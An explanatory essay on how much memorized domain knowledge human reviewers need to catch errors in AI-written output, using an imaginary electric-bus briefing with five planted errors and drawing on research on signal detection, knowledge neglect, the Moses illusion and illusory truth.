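# How much memorized domain knowledge human reviewers need to catch AI errors

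## What a reviewer does and the kinds of knowledge involved

A reviewer is a person who reads what an AI system has produced and decides whether to accept, correct or reject it. Examples include a radiologist who signs off on an AI-drafted scan report and a programmer who reads AI-written code before adding it to a product.

Review matters more as AI systems take on more of the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026) write in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* that automation has long moved workers from performing tasks to supervising them, while leaving them responsible for the results. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) likewise holds that whoever sends out AI-assisted work is responsible for it. In some fields, review is a legal duty. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and the European Data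 Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers oversight effective only when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes".

Human overseers can fail to detect inaccurate AI output, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022) argue that users often have no independent way to tell whether a system's output is correct. The traditional remedy is to know the subject well. But a search engine or an AI system can now supply most facts in seconds, so it is no longer obvious how much of the subject a reviewer needs to memorize.

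### A briefing with five errors

Suppose that a city council asks an AI system whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and that an official must check the reply before the council votes. The city, the reply and the journal in it are all imaginary:

> The city's 40 diesel buses each burn about 400,000 litres of fuel a year. Electric buses also need less upkeep, and a 2023 article in the Journal of Municipal Fleets put the saving at half. Cities with electric buses have higher ridership than cities without them, so the change will bring in passengers. The net cost of the switch is the price of the new vehicles, less the savings on fuel and upkeep. The council should replace all 52 diesel buses by 2032.

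The journal article does not exist. A city bus burns about 25,000 litres a year, not 400,000. The fleet has 40 buses in the opening sentence and 52 in the last. The cost estimate leaves out the chargers and the new grid connection at the depot, which is an error of omission. The conclusion about ridership does not follow from the facts given, though they may well be true. Large, rich cities are likely to have both more electric buses and more passengers, so the comparison does not show that the buses attract the passengers.

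### Noticing, checking and acting

The official has to notice that something may be wrong, check whether it is, and then act on the result. Gaube and colleagues instead divide the process into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, but they too separate what a person needs to notice a problem from what the person needs to act on it.

On their account, an overseer notices a problem only if a cue to it is available and the overseer detects the cue and interprets it correctly. The figure of 400,000 litres is an available cue because it is on the page, but the official still has to stop at it and realize that it is far too large for a bus. The citation gives the official much less to go on, because a reference to an invented article can look exactly like a real one.

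In ordinary prose, noticing errors seems to be harder than correcting them. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, gave 24 young and 24 older adults passages of about 350 words, each with 24 seeded errors (errors planted to measure how many a reader catches). In half of the passages, bold italic type marked the errors, so participants only had to correct them. They missed 39% of the unmarked errors but wrongly corrected only 7% of the marked ones. Haste does not explain this, since they had seven minutes per passage. Errors of meaning, such as "moon" for "sun", were the hardest. In the unmarked passages, participants found and fixed 39% of these, compared with 76% of misspellings. They presumably knew the difference between the sun and the moon, but that knowledge was not enough to make them notice the wrong word.

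When the subject is difficult, a reviewer may be able to locate an error but not correct it. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, had 16 students at a Shanghai high school, eight strong in mathematics and eight average, examine flawed solutions while thinking aloud. One solution sought the smallest value of 1/x + 2/y for positive x and y that add up to 1. It used a valid inequality twice, but the two sides are equal only when x = y in one use and only when y = 2x in the other. These conditions can't both hold, so the expression never reaches the claimed minimum. All eight strong students located and corrected the error. Five of the average students located it, but only two could write a correct solution. The sample is small, but a gap between locating and correcting errors is plausible. It matters for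 review because a reviewer who can locate an error but not correct it can still reject the work or pass it to someone else.

Some checks demand much more of a reviewer than others. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on university mathematics, distinguishes bounded checks from unbounded ones. A bounded check is easy and local. For example, a student who could never have solved an equation can still substitute the proposed solution and see whether the two sides balance. An unbounded check has no such shortcut. Deciding whether a growth process calls for one type of model or another takes nearly as much competence as building the model, and Osano thinks it often takes more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. The bus briefing needs both types of check. A reviewer can search for the journal article in a minute without knowing anything about buses, but no comparably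 easy check settles whether the ridership argument holds.

A reviewer short of time must also choose what to check, and the choice matters. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer caught 32% of seeded defects with one look-up and all of them with nine. Noticing possible errors therefore helps the reviewer decide where to look before any checking starts.

Acting on an error depends partly on things other than knowledge. Gaube and colleagues list authority, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation alongside relevant skill, and add that an intervention has to be feasible at the time. An official who spots the missing chargers an hour before the vote, with no power to postpone it, can do little about them. But acting also requires knowledge of the field, because someone has to judge how much each error matters, for example that the false citation is embarrassing but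 the missing chargers could change the decision.

### Kinds of knowledge

Psychologists distinguish recall, which is producing a fact from memory without being shown it, from recognition, which is judging whether something shown is familiar or fits. An official who could not say how much fuel a bus burns in a year, but who doubts a figure of 400,000 litres, fails at recall but succeeds at recognition. Performance on the two can differ measurably. Shafto's older participants detected misspellings about as well as the young ones, but were worse at producing the right spelling when the type showed them where the error was.

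Reviewers need more than recognition, even though they always have the statement in front of them. A reviewer relying on a sense of what fits will reject 400,000 litres but will probably accept 30,000 even if it is wrong, and has nothing to react to when an item is missing.

To notice what is missing, a reviewer needs a schema, an organized body of knowledge about what to expect in a kind of situation. *Schema* (Gureckis and Goldstone, 2010) gives the example of people who have spent time in classrooms. They expect a chalkboard, bookshelves and chairs, and don't need to consider each item in turn when they walk into one. These expectations also let them infer things about a classroom they have only read about. An absence can therefore stand out to them. Someone with a schema for running a bus fleet expects a depot, a way to refuel, drivers, mechanics and spare vehicles, so they may ask where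 the electric buses will charge. A schema is part of what memory holds, whereas recall and recognition are ways of using memory. It connects many facts without requiring any one of them to be exact.

A diagnostic cue, by contrast, is a feature of the material that separates correct cases from incorrect ones. The word "so" is a fair cue to a faulty inference when it follows a comparison between cities that differ in many other ways. A confident tone is a poor cue if it is equally common in correct and incorrect statements. A person can learn some cues without learning much about the field, but needs background knowledge to interpret others.

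All of this is knowledge about things, whereas procedural knowledge is knowing how to do something. People can have one without the other. Osano describes students who can state the formal definition of a limit in calculus but cannot use it to decide whether a function satisfies it. Shen and Tamkin make a related distinction for programmers who supervise AI-written code, sorting the relevant skills into debugging, reading code, writing code and understanding concepts. They expect remembering the exact syntax of functions to matter less as AI tools spread. They left code-writing questions out of their test, partly because programmers can easily fix syntax errors with a web search or a query to an AI system. This was a test design decision rather than a finding, but it shows which part of a programmer's knowledge they considered replaceable.

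The word "memorized" can blur these distinctions. An official might know that the city's buses burn 41 litres per 100 kilometres, or only that a bus uses tens of thousands of litres a year rather than hundreds of thousands, or might just have a good understanding of how a bus service fits together. Only the exact figure is memorized in the strict sense of being a specific fact that a person can produce unaided. The rough magnitude and the general understanding are also in memory, so "stored knowledge" is a better name for all three, but a person can keep those two after forgetting nearly every exact figure. The claim that reviewers need to have memorized the field is much stronger if it means they need exact figures than if it means they need a working understanding of the subject.

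Here is what could expose each of the five errors in the briefing. "Expectation" covers rough magnitudes and schemas, and "internal consistency" means comparing one part of the text with another.

| Error | Look-up | Internal consistency | Expectation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False citation | Yes: a search finds no such article | No | Seldom: only for someone who knows the journals | No |
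| Wrong figure (400,000 litres) | Yes: the city's fuel bills | No: no other figure bears on it | Yes, because the error is so large | Partly: it comes to over 1,000 litres a day, more than a bus's tank holds |
| Contradiction (40 or 52 buses) | Only to learn which number is right | Yes | Only for someone who knows the fleet | Hardly needed |
| Missing chargers and grid connection | Only once the reviewer thinks to ask | No | Yes: a schema for running a fleet | Partly: by asking what an electric bus needs in order to run |
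| Wrong inference about ridership | No: both facts may check out | No | Perhaps: for someone who knows which cities buy electric buses | Yes |

Catching these errors doesn't strictly require a memorized figure, largely because the fuel figure is so far off. If the wrong figure had been 30,000 litres instead of 400,000, the official could have caught it only by checking the fuel bills or by having memorized the exact figure, and would have had little reason to check the bills. The table also covers only what could expose an error to someone looking for one, and Shafto's proofreaders missed more than a third of the errors they were looking for.

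### Cognitive offloading and automation bias

An official who leaves the fuel figures to the city's accounts is engaging in cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines this as using physical action to change what a task demands so that it takes less mental effort. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) gives counting on one's fingers and setting a reminder as examples. For a reviewer, it means using an outside aid in place of memory or reasoning. Looking up a fuel bill offloads a fact, whereas asking the AI system that wrote the briefing whether the briefing is sound offloads the review itself.

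Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves, so that its errors pass. A reviewer may stop paying attention because the system is usually right, or may read carefully and defer to it anyway. Offloading doesn't have to involve this bias, since a person can look up every number and remain suspicious. Suspicion is not a cure, however, because people also go wrong by relying on automation too little, as Peh and colleagues stress. They describe good reliance as calibrated, meaning trust matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. They conclude that a test has to measure both how well people catch AI errors and how well they leave correct output alone.

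### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The standard tool for measuring both is signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions based on uncertain evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to people who oversee AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. A reviewer scores a hit by flagging a wrong statement, a miss by letting one pass, and a false alarm by flagging a correct statement. The hit rate is the share of wrong statements flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct statements flagged.

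A reviewer's hit rate, the share of errors they catch, is not very informative by itself. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, imagines a memory test in which a person studies 25 faces, then sees only those faces again and says whether each is familiar. Someone who remembers nothing can get a perfect score by answering "yes" every time. In the same way, a reviewer who objects to everything catches every error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models acting as overseers, gives the less extreme example of an overseer that catches 99% of errors but also rejects 58% of correct recommendations (its false-alarm rate).

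The theory deals with this by separating two things. Each statement gives the reviewer some strength of suspicion, and wrong statements give more of it on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

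Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d' of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell wrong statements from correct ones. Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves d' the same. Wixted compares a person with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% to another with 98% and 50%. Both have a d' of about 2.0 and differ only in how readily they say "yes", but with equal numbers of old and new faces, the first answers 84% of the questions correctly and the second only 74%.

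Now take an AI-written text of 100 statements, 10 of them wrong, and give it to two reviewers.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements flagged, of 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Correct statements flagged, of 90 | 27 | 1 |
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| d' | 0.84 − (−0.52) ≈ 1.4 | 0 − (−2.29) ≈ 2.3 |
| Errors that get through | 2 | 5 |

B discriminates better than A but lets more errors through, because B objects only when nearly certain. Under the model, B would catch about 96% of the errors if B lowered the threshold until the false-alarm rate matched A's. A would catch about 18% if A became as sparing with objections as B. B might therefore only need an instruction to object more readily, while A needs something that makes wrong statements look more different from correct ones, such as better knowledge of the subject or better cues.

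Whether an employer should prefer A or B depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A flags 35 statements, and 27 of those flags are false alarms that waste someone's time. B flags six, with one false alarm. If a missed error could kill a patient, A's two misses are better than B's five. Overall accuracy is a bad guide here because a person who accepts the whole text unread would judge 90 of the 100 statements correctly, compared with 71 for A and 94 for B.

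Small tests make these numbers imprecise. With ten seeded errors, one more hit for B would raise d' by about a quarter of a point. A reviewer who catches all ten has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite, so researchers apply a correction. Wixted's correction subtracts half an item, so ten out of ten becomes 0.95. Errors of omission fit this method poorly because there is no statement to flag, and an experimenter has to score whether the reviewer names what is missing.

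A hit can also be luck. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore records a "right-reason hit", in which the overseer rejects an error and also names the criterion that it violated. An official who flags the ridership sentence out of dislike for electric buses scores an ordinary hit. Only one who objects that the comparison does not establish a cause has found the error. (In machine learning "recall" is another name for the hit rate, which has nothing to do with recall from memory.)

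## The argument that facts must be in memory

One way to make wrong statements stand out is to know more about their subject. Some writers on education go further. They hold that the knowledge has to be in the reader's own head, because a fact that a person could look up is no help until something prompts the person to look. Applied to reviewers, the argument goes like this:

1. A reviewer can't check every claim, so the reviewer has to choose which ones to doubt.
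2. A reviewer doubts a claim when it conflicts with something that comes to mind while reading.
3. Only what the reviewer has stored in memory can come to mind at that moment.
4. A reviewer who lacks the relevant knowledge therefore accepts the error without feeling any doubt.

If this is right, the city's fuel bills are of little use to an official who knows nothing about buses, because the official will never think to check them.

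### The case for stored knowledge

Hirsch (2000) argued in *'You Can Always Look It Up' ... Or Can You?* that children who know few facts are also bad at looking facts up. He was answering American educators who thought schools could stop teaching detailed information because children could find it on the Internet. His main evidence came from the psychologists George Miller and Patricia Gildea, who studied children using a dictionary to learn new words. The children wrote sentences such as "Mrs. Morrow stimulated the soup", after reading that to stimulate is to stir up. The definition was correct, but they didn't know enough about the word to see that their sentence was wrong.

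Hirsch gives two reasons for such failures. The first is that people can take in only three or four new items before they start forgetting some, so someone who already knows most of an encyclopedia entry learns more from it than a beginner does. For example, an informed reader of an entry on planets might learn whether asteroids count as planets, while a beginner who doesn't know that the sun is a star is still puzzling over the phrase "another star". The second is that readers need to know most of the words in a text to understand it, about 95% according to an estimate Hirsch reports.

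All of this concerns learning, not catching errors. It suggests that a reviewer who looks something up must know enough to understand the result, but it doesn't show that a reviewer needs memorized facts to suspect an error in the first place.

Oakley, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *The Memory Paradox*, make that second claim directly. They imagine someone who types 5 × 10 into a calculator and sees 500. A person who knows the multiplication table expects 50 and is surprised at once. Neuroscientists call this mismatch between expectation and outcome a prediction error. A person who has always left arithmetic to the calculator has no expectation for 500 to contradict. Oakley and colleagues extend the example to a hypothetical nurse who never learned the tables, keys in a wrong number and gives ten times the intended dose without noticing.

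They also distinguish a schema from a "pointer", which is a memory of where to find something. An official who remembers that the finance department keeps the fuel bills has a pointer, but can't tell from it how many litres to expect. Oakley and colleagues conclude that people with well-developed schemas can detect inaccuracies in AI output, whereas learners without them may accept whatever sounds plausible. They base this conclusion on how memory works, not on an experiment with reviewers. They don't demand that people memorize everything, and they accept that experts with solid schemas can safely offload some details.

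The argument is most persuasive when people have no time to stop and look things up. Suppose a lecturer remarks that urban sprawl is a primary driver of land-use change around the world. Human settlements cover something like 1% to 3% of the Earth's land, crops about 11% and grazing about 26%. A listener who knows this has reason to question the remark. Anyone else could find the figures in half a minute, but would first have to suspect the remark and work out which figures were relevant, all while the lecture continued. The figures don't refute the remark, though, because they describe how people use land now and the remark was about change. In review, memorized facts often give people a reason to check a claim without settling whether it is true.

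*The Memory Paradox* also makes a much more disputed claim, that schools helped lower IQ scores by turning away from memorization while calculators and computers spread. Scores rose by about three points a decade through most of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Among people born after the mid-1970s, they began to fall in several rich countries, in Norway by up to seven points per generation. The decline also appears between older and younger siblings, which counts against simple genetic or demographic explanations but leaves many possible environmental causes. The case for blaming schools rests heavily on timing, and Oakley and colleagues acknowledge that correlation isn't causation. Their account of error detection doesn't depend on this claim, because someone who has no idea what 5 × 10 should be can miss an extra zero in the answer whether or not national IQ scores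 have fallen.

### Do readers compare claims with what they know?

There is good experimental evidence that they do. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert had proposed that people first accept whatever they understand and reject it only afterwards, with effort. His experiments used invented facts that nobody could know anything about. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008) repeated the procedure with real facts in *You don't have to believe everything you read*.

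In their first experiment, 36 psychology students read short statements, each followed by the word "true" or "false", and later had to say which were true. In half of the trials a tone distracted them while the label was on the screen. Some of the false statements concerned matters on which students had little knowledge, such as whether toothpaste contains sulfur. For these, distraction lowered correct answers from 55% to 45%. Other false statements contradicted something that students firmly believed, such as "Soft soap is edible". For these, the drop was only from 83% to 79%, and it wasn't statistically significant. (Answers that came too late counted as wrong, so 50% is not the score to expect from guessing.)

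Another of their experiments is closer to what a reviewer goes through, because the participants weren't asked whether anything was true. Thirty-two students saw three-word statements one word at a time and had to judge only whether a word was spelled correctly. When the last word was spelled correctly, they took an average of 744 milliseconds to say so if the statement was true, but 893 milliseconds if it was false. This delay suggests that readers automatically compare statements with their knowledge, even when the task doesn't require it.

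This supports the idea that doubt can come from a conflict with memory, but the conditions were favourable. People in a separate group had rejected the false statements in 98% of their judgments, with high confidence. Richter and colleagues expect quick rejection only when the reader's knowledge is accessible, certain and relevant. A delay of a seventh of a second is also very different from an objection, and people often overlook statements that contradict things they know.

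### Other sources of doubt

Readers hesitate when a sentence conflicts with the text they are reading, as well as when it conflicts with what they already know. Van Moort, Koornneef and van den Broek (2018), in *Validation*, had 58 university students read short texts about well-known historical topics. Some texts contained a historically false sentence, such as one saying the Titanic withstood its collision with the iceberg, while others contained a sentence that clashed with what the text had led the reader to expect. Reading times showed that the two kinds of conflict affected readers at different times. Only the effect of conflicts with background knowledge depended on a reader's working memory, the small store that holds information in use.

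An official who knows nothing about the fleet can therefore notice that a briefing gives its size as 40 buses in one place and 52 in another. The official only has to remember something read a minute earlier, but can still miss the contradiction. Van Moort and colleagues explain that both pieces of information have to be active in the reader's mind at the same time, so a contradiction across 30 pages is presumably much harder to notice than one across four sentences.

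A claim may also look suspicious because it has no source, uses an odd unit or is written in a different style from the rest. A reviewer can spot these signs with little knowledge of the subject, but, like a confident tone, they are poor cues to error if correct statements show them just as often. A missing source is a good reason to check a figure, though it is weak evidence that the figure is wrong.

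Reviewers can also choose what to check without first doubting a claim. Checking everything in a long document takes too long, since 100 statements at three minutes each take five hours, but an office can require its staff to look up every citation and every figure that affects the cost. The official would then find the real fuel consumption even if 400,000 litres had seemed reasonable. Software may also flag claims for a person to examine.

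Rules like these don't catch omissions, since nobody can look up a sentence that isn't there. A checklist can catch some of them. If it includes the question "Where will the vehicles refuel?", a reviewer with no schema for running a fleet may still notice that the briefing leaves out the chargers. Whoever wrote the checklist needed that schema, but the reviewer doesn't need to memorize it. Checklists are therefore an exception to the claim that only stored knowledge can come to mind while reading, though they cover only the omissions their writers foresaw.

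### How exact does the knowledge have to be?

Rough magnitudes can often replace exact figures. The listener in the lecture hall only needs to know that farming takes up far more land than cities do, not the figures of 2%, 11% and 26%. A person can also use a few reference numbers, such as the size of a bus's fuel tank, to estimate roughly what a figure should be.

The precision a reviewer needs depends on the size of the error. A simple model shows how. Suppose that a reviewer's private estimates are typically off by a factor *f*, in either direction, and that an AI system sometimes overstates a number by a factor *k*. If the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with *f* as one standard deviation, the reviewer's sensitivity is

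d' = log(*k*) / log(*f*)

If a reviewer's estimates are typically off by a factor of two, the briefing's 400,000 litres, which is 16 times the realistic figure of 25,000, gives a d' of 4. The reviewer will almost never confuse it with a correct figure. A figure of 30,000 is 1.2 times the realistic one, and d' falls to about 0.26, which is little better than guessing. To reach a d' of 2 on that error, the reviewer's estimates would have to be within about 10% of the truth.

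The nurse's tenfold overdose is therefore easy to catch with rough knowledge. Someone who knows only that the usual dose is "a few milligrams" could notice it without any multiplication table, and might also stop on finding that the dose calls for ten vials. But to notice a 20% overdose, the nurse would need to remember the correct dose quite precisely or routinely check every dose.

### Knowing that one doesn't know

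People can be aware of their own ignorance, which counts against the claim that a reviewer without the relevant knowledge feels no doubt. The US Institute of Education Sciences describes a study in which researchers tested middle and high school students on topics such as ecology, immigration and wind power, then gave them several sources to read. The first test included an "I don't know" option. Students who chose it understood the sources better than students who had answered wrongly, and were nearly three times as likely to learn from sources that gave the correct information. The researchers suggest that students who admitted ignorance may have read with different goals.

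An official who thinks "I have no idea how much fuel a bus uses" likewise has a reason to check the fuel bills. It is less clear how often people have this thought. The students had a question to answer and a box to tick, whereas a reviewer reading a fluent paragraph has neither. It may help to ask reviewers whether they know each claim is true or are just accepting it, but the study measured learning and didn't test whether this improves error detection.

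The result also shows that memory doesn't help if what is remembered is wrong. An official who mistakenly believes that buses burn 400,000 litres will accept the error and may object to the correct figure. An official who knows nothing about the subject, and is aware of that, would do better.

### How much knowledge is too little?

*How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?* (O'Reilly, Wang and Sabatini, 2019) estimates how much knowledge readers need, using tests taken by 3,534 American high school students. The students first decided which of 44 words had to do with ecosystems and answered multiple-choice questions on the subject. They then read texts about ecosystems and answered 34 questions about the texts.

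The researchers used broken-line regression. Ordinary linear regression finds the straight line that best fits the data, here with knowledge on the horizontal axis and comprehension on the vertical. Broken-line regression fits a line that bends once, and places the bend where it gives the best fit. A marked bend suggests that the relationship between knowledge and comprehension changes at that point.

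Extra knowledge made little difference to comprehension until students scored about 59% on the knowledge test, where the slope rose from 0.18 to 0.81. On the usual reading of such slopes, a student one standard deviation ahead of another in knowledge would be 0.18 standard deviations ahead in comprehension if both were below that score, and 0.81 if both were above it. Comprehension didn't jump at 59%, so students just above it understood about as much as students just below.

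Edutopia's *Research Zeroes In on a Barrier to Reading (Plus, Tips for Teachers)* describes the 59% threshold both as being unfamiliar with 59% of the terms and as scoring less than 59% on the test, which can't both be right. A reader can catch the contradiction by comparing two paragraphs, but needs another source to settle it. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Lack of Background Knowledge Can Hinder Reading Comprehension* confirms that the threshold was 59% correct. Someone guessing on the word list would get about half of it right, so the threshold is not very far above guessing and doesn't mean that students needed to know 59% of ecology. That could also explain part of the bend, because differences between low scores may be mostly luck, which doesn't predict comprehension on another test.

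The knowledge that mattered was fairly basic. Recognizing "ecosystems", "habitat" and "species" as relevant was more strongly linked with comprehension than recognizing "bioremediation" or "fauna". Knowledge of a different topic couldn't fully explain the pattern, so the students who did well didn't just know more about everything. But the study doesn't show whether facts or concepts mattered more. In IES's *What Types of Knowledge Matters for What Types of Comprehension?*, a summary of the wider project, basic and conceptual knowledge were statistically inseparable. The project was also exploratory and had no control condition, so it didn't test whether teaching students more ecology would improve their comprehension.

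Even if the threshold is real, it applies to understanding a text, and a reviewer can understand a false statement without noticing that it is false. For example, "Each bus burns about 400,000 litres of fuel a year" is easy to understand even if the reader doesn't notice that the figure is wrong. Some of the 34 questions asked students to recognize incorrect information, but others asked them to summarize or apply what they had read, and the analysis used overall comprehension. Students also knew from the questions that there was something to find.

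Finding a knowledge threshold for error detection would take a different experiment, in which people with varying knowledge of a subject read texts with planted errors and researchers record both hits and false alarms. Researchers would probably find several thresholds, because errors differ so much in the knowledge needed to catch them.

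## Why people miss errors that contradict what they know

Reviewers can miss an error even when they know the fact it contradicts. Psychologists call this failure to use stored knowledge "knowledge neglect." It is a problem for the argument that reviewers must memorize facts, because that argument holds only if a memorized fact comes to mind when a claim conflicts with it.

### The Moses illusion

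The best-known example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People usually answer "two", although in the Bible Noah took the animals. The psychologists Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this "Moses illusion" in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable, but people who knew the right names still gave the expected answer to four such trick questions 52.3% of the time, as Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) report in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*. Vanderbilt University's *Fact or fake the role of knowledge neglect in misinformation* (2020) gives a non-biblical example, asking which museum houses Michelangelo's Mona Lisa, and describes a study in which Duke undergraduates overlooked 41% of such errors.

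People who answer a question despite a mistake in it don't seem to be noticing the mistake and politely overlooking it, as they might when a friend mixes up two names. In 1991, Reder and Kusbit told some participants to take the questions literally and others to ignore small mistakes. If people were noticing the mistakes and overlooking them, taking the questions literally should have been easier, since it saves them a step. But the participants told to take the questions literally were slower and made more errors.

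Speckmann and Unkelbach made it even easier to object by giving every multiple-choice question an option for "no valid answer". They ran four experiments with 914 people in total. In the second, 20 of the 40 questions contained an error. Participants gave the "Moses" answer, the one that would have been right without the error, to 53% of these and chose the "no valid answer" option for only about a third. They later got 73% of open questions about the facts right, such as "Which biblical figure took two animals of each kind on the Ark?" Leaving out the questions whose facts a participant didn't know reduced "Moses" answers only from 54% to 52%.

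The last two experiments tested whether people missed the errors because they weren't trying. Some students won 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, so they could earn up to €12. They gave the "Moses" answer to 7.8 of the 20 distorted questions on average, compared with 8.9 for students without the incentive, largely because they chose "don't know" more often. The average answers imply a sensitivity (d') of about 1.1 in both groups, so the incentive made students more cautious but hardly any better at telling distorted questions from sound ones.

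### Partial matching

The leading explanation is partial matching, which Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) describe in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*. Applied to the Moses question, it works like this:

1. The animals and the Ark bring the story of the flood to mind.
2. The reader compares the question with that memory, but only roughly. Moses fits fairly well because he, like Noah, is a male leader from the Bible.
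3. If the overlap is large enough, the reader accepts the question and answers "two".
4. If the overlap is too small, the reader inspects the question more carefully, and may then realize that the name should be Noah.

The reader can therefore answer without retrieving the name "Noah". Rough matching usually works well because people often choose slightly wrong words, and a listener who stopped at each one would struggle to follow a conversation.

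The account predicts that people will notice errors more easily when the errors are further in meaning from the truth. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon, the illusion disappeared. A similar name can also cause people to miss an error. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, Shafto and MacKay (2000) asked people about the famous line Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accepted the question, though they knew that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician.

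Developers train language models to predict likely text, so when a model gets a word wrong, the wrong word will often be plausible in context. Suppose an AI-written summary of a patient's notes attributes hyperkalaemia (too much potassium in the blood) to the drug furosemide, which tends to cause hypokalaemia (too little). A doctor who knows this might still read past the error, because the two words look almost the same and belong to the same subject. The doctor would be much more likely to stop if the summary attributed a broken leg to furosemide. The hardest errors to notice can be very serious, since a small change in wording can reverse the treatment a patient needs.

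Partial matching also limits how much rough knowledge of magnitudes helps. An official who knows roughly how much fuel a bus burns is very likely to reject a figure of 400,000 litres a year, but only if they compare it with what they know. They may never make the comparison if they notice only that the sentence gives a large number of litres, as they expected.

Reviewers might catch more of these errors by turning statements into open questions. Speckmann and Unkelbach's participants could supply the right name far more often than they objected to a wrong one. A doctor who asks "What does furosemide do to potassium?" before rereading the summary has to recall the answer, and can then compare it with the text. A vague sense of familiarity with the fact isn't enough for this. But questioning every sentence this way would take too long, and these experiments didn't test it as a method of review.

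### Fast and slow detection

If partial matching comes first and careful inspection second, people should need time to catch an error. Beucler and colleagues tested this by asking 100 Americans each question twice. Participants first had five seconds to answer while remembering a pattern of crosses. They then saw the question again and could take as long as they liked. Ten of the 20 questions contained an error. For example, one asked who found the glass slipper that Snow White left at the ball.

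Participants caught 20% of the errors when they first answered and 36% when they gave their final answers. Time to think helped, but in 63% of cases they missed the error both times. Their final answers to the undistorted questions were 92% correct, so lack of knowledge can't explain most of the misses.

Some people evidently catch some errors almost at once, without a slow second look. When a participant's final answer was correct, the first answer had already been correct 46% of the time on average. This fell to 28% in a second experiment with a four-second limit and a harder pattern to remember.

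A third experiment, with 200 people, varied how closely the wrong word resembled the right one. For example, some participants read that Moses took the animals on the ark and others that Goliath did. With unlimited time, participants caught 30% of the closer substitutes and 47% of the more distant ones, so they missed more than half of even the easier errors. Under time pressure, they caught 14% and 29%.

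However, people who missed an error were often a little less confident. In the first experiment, their average confidence in their quick answers was 72% when they missed an error, compared with 90% when they correctly answered a question without an error. Beucler and colleagues think the correct fact was active in memory, though not strongly enough to change the answer. Another possibility is that some participants only half knew the fact, which would make them both less confident and more likely to miss the error.

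Either way, asking reviewers to rate their confidence in each statement might help them decide what to check. The ratings would be an imperfect guide, since 72% is still fairly high confidence. Beucler and colleagues also caution that a drop in confidence does not necessarily mean that a person consciously noticed anything.

### Experts miss errors too

Most people rarely think about Noah, so it would be reasonable to expect fewer misses from someone who uses the relevant facts every day. Cantor and Marsh (2017) tested this in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*. They gave biology and history graduate students questions from both fields and asked them to watch for errors while answering. One question was "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (The forty-niners went to California for gold.)

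Expertise made the students less likely to fall for errors in their own field and less likely to repeat them later. But they still missed some, even when Cantor and Marsh put the errors in bold and underlined them, so they probably had not skipped the words. An article in The Conversation reports that some biology graduate students missed the error in a question stating that water contains two atoms of helium, and tried to answer it.

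Cantor and Marsh conclude that even experts sometimes use shortcuts to judge whether something is true instead of retrieving the relevant fact. Their participants were students answering short questions, so a practising expert reviewing a long report may do better or worse. Still, the result suggests that reviewers can miss errors even when they know the material well.

Drawing attention to a word may also help less than it appears to. Erickson and Mattson got only 26.5% "Moses" answers when they put the name at the start of a statement and asked whether the statement was true. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) argue in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* that such gains come from people lowering their threshold for objecting. Their participants became readier to reject any question, including sound ones. Highlighting every name and number in an office document might similarly lead reviewers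 to object more often without making them better at telling which names and numbers are wrong.

### Repeated falsehoods

People are more likely to believe a statement if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take this ease, or fluency, as a sign of truth. In a typical experiment, participants rate how interesting some statements are, then judge whether each statement in a mix of old and new ones is true.

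In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repeating a false statement, such as "The Atlantic is the largest ocean," made it seem truer even when it contradicted what participants knew. Researchers had long assumed that repetition would have this effect only when people didn't know the answer. They also compared two models. In one, people search their memory first and rely on fluency, the ease of processing a statement, only if they find nothing. In the other, people can skip that search and accept a statement because it feels easy to process. The second model fitted their data better.

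Shechter and Klauer (2025) dispute this in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*. They point out that Fazio and colleagues counted a false statement as "known" if as few as 60% of people in a separate group had judged it correctly. When they improved the memory-first model and reanalysed seven sets of data, neither model clearly fitted better. When they then tested 198 people on statements that included obvious falsehoods, the memory-first model fitted much better. Repetition still had some effect on the obvious falsehoods, but less than on plausible ones.

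In a second experiment, Shechter and Klauer showed 126 people a hint before each statement. For example, before judging whether a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, some people read that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. People were far better at telling true statements from false ones after relevant hints than after irrelevant ones, but the relevant hints didn't reduce the effect of repetition. A hint like this nearly gives the answer away, so the result doesn't show that a vaguer reminder would work as well.

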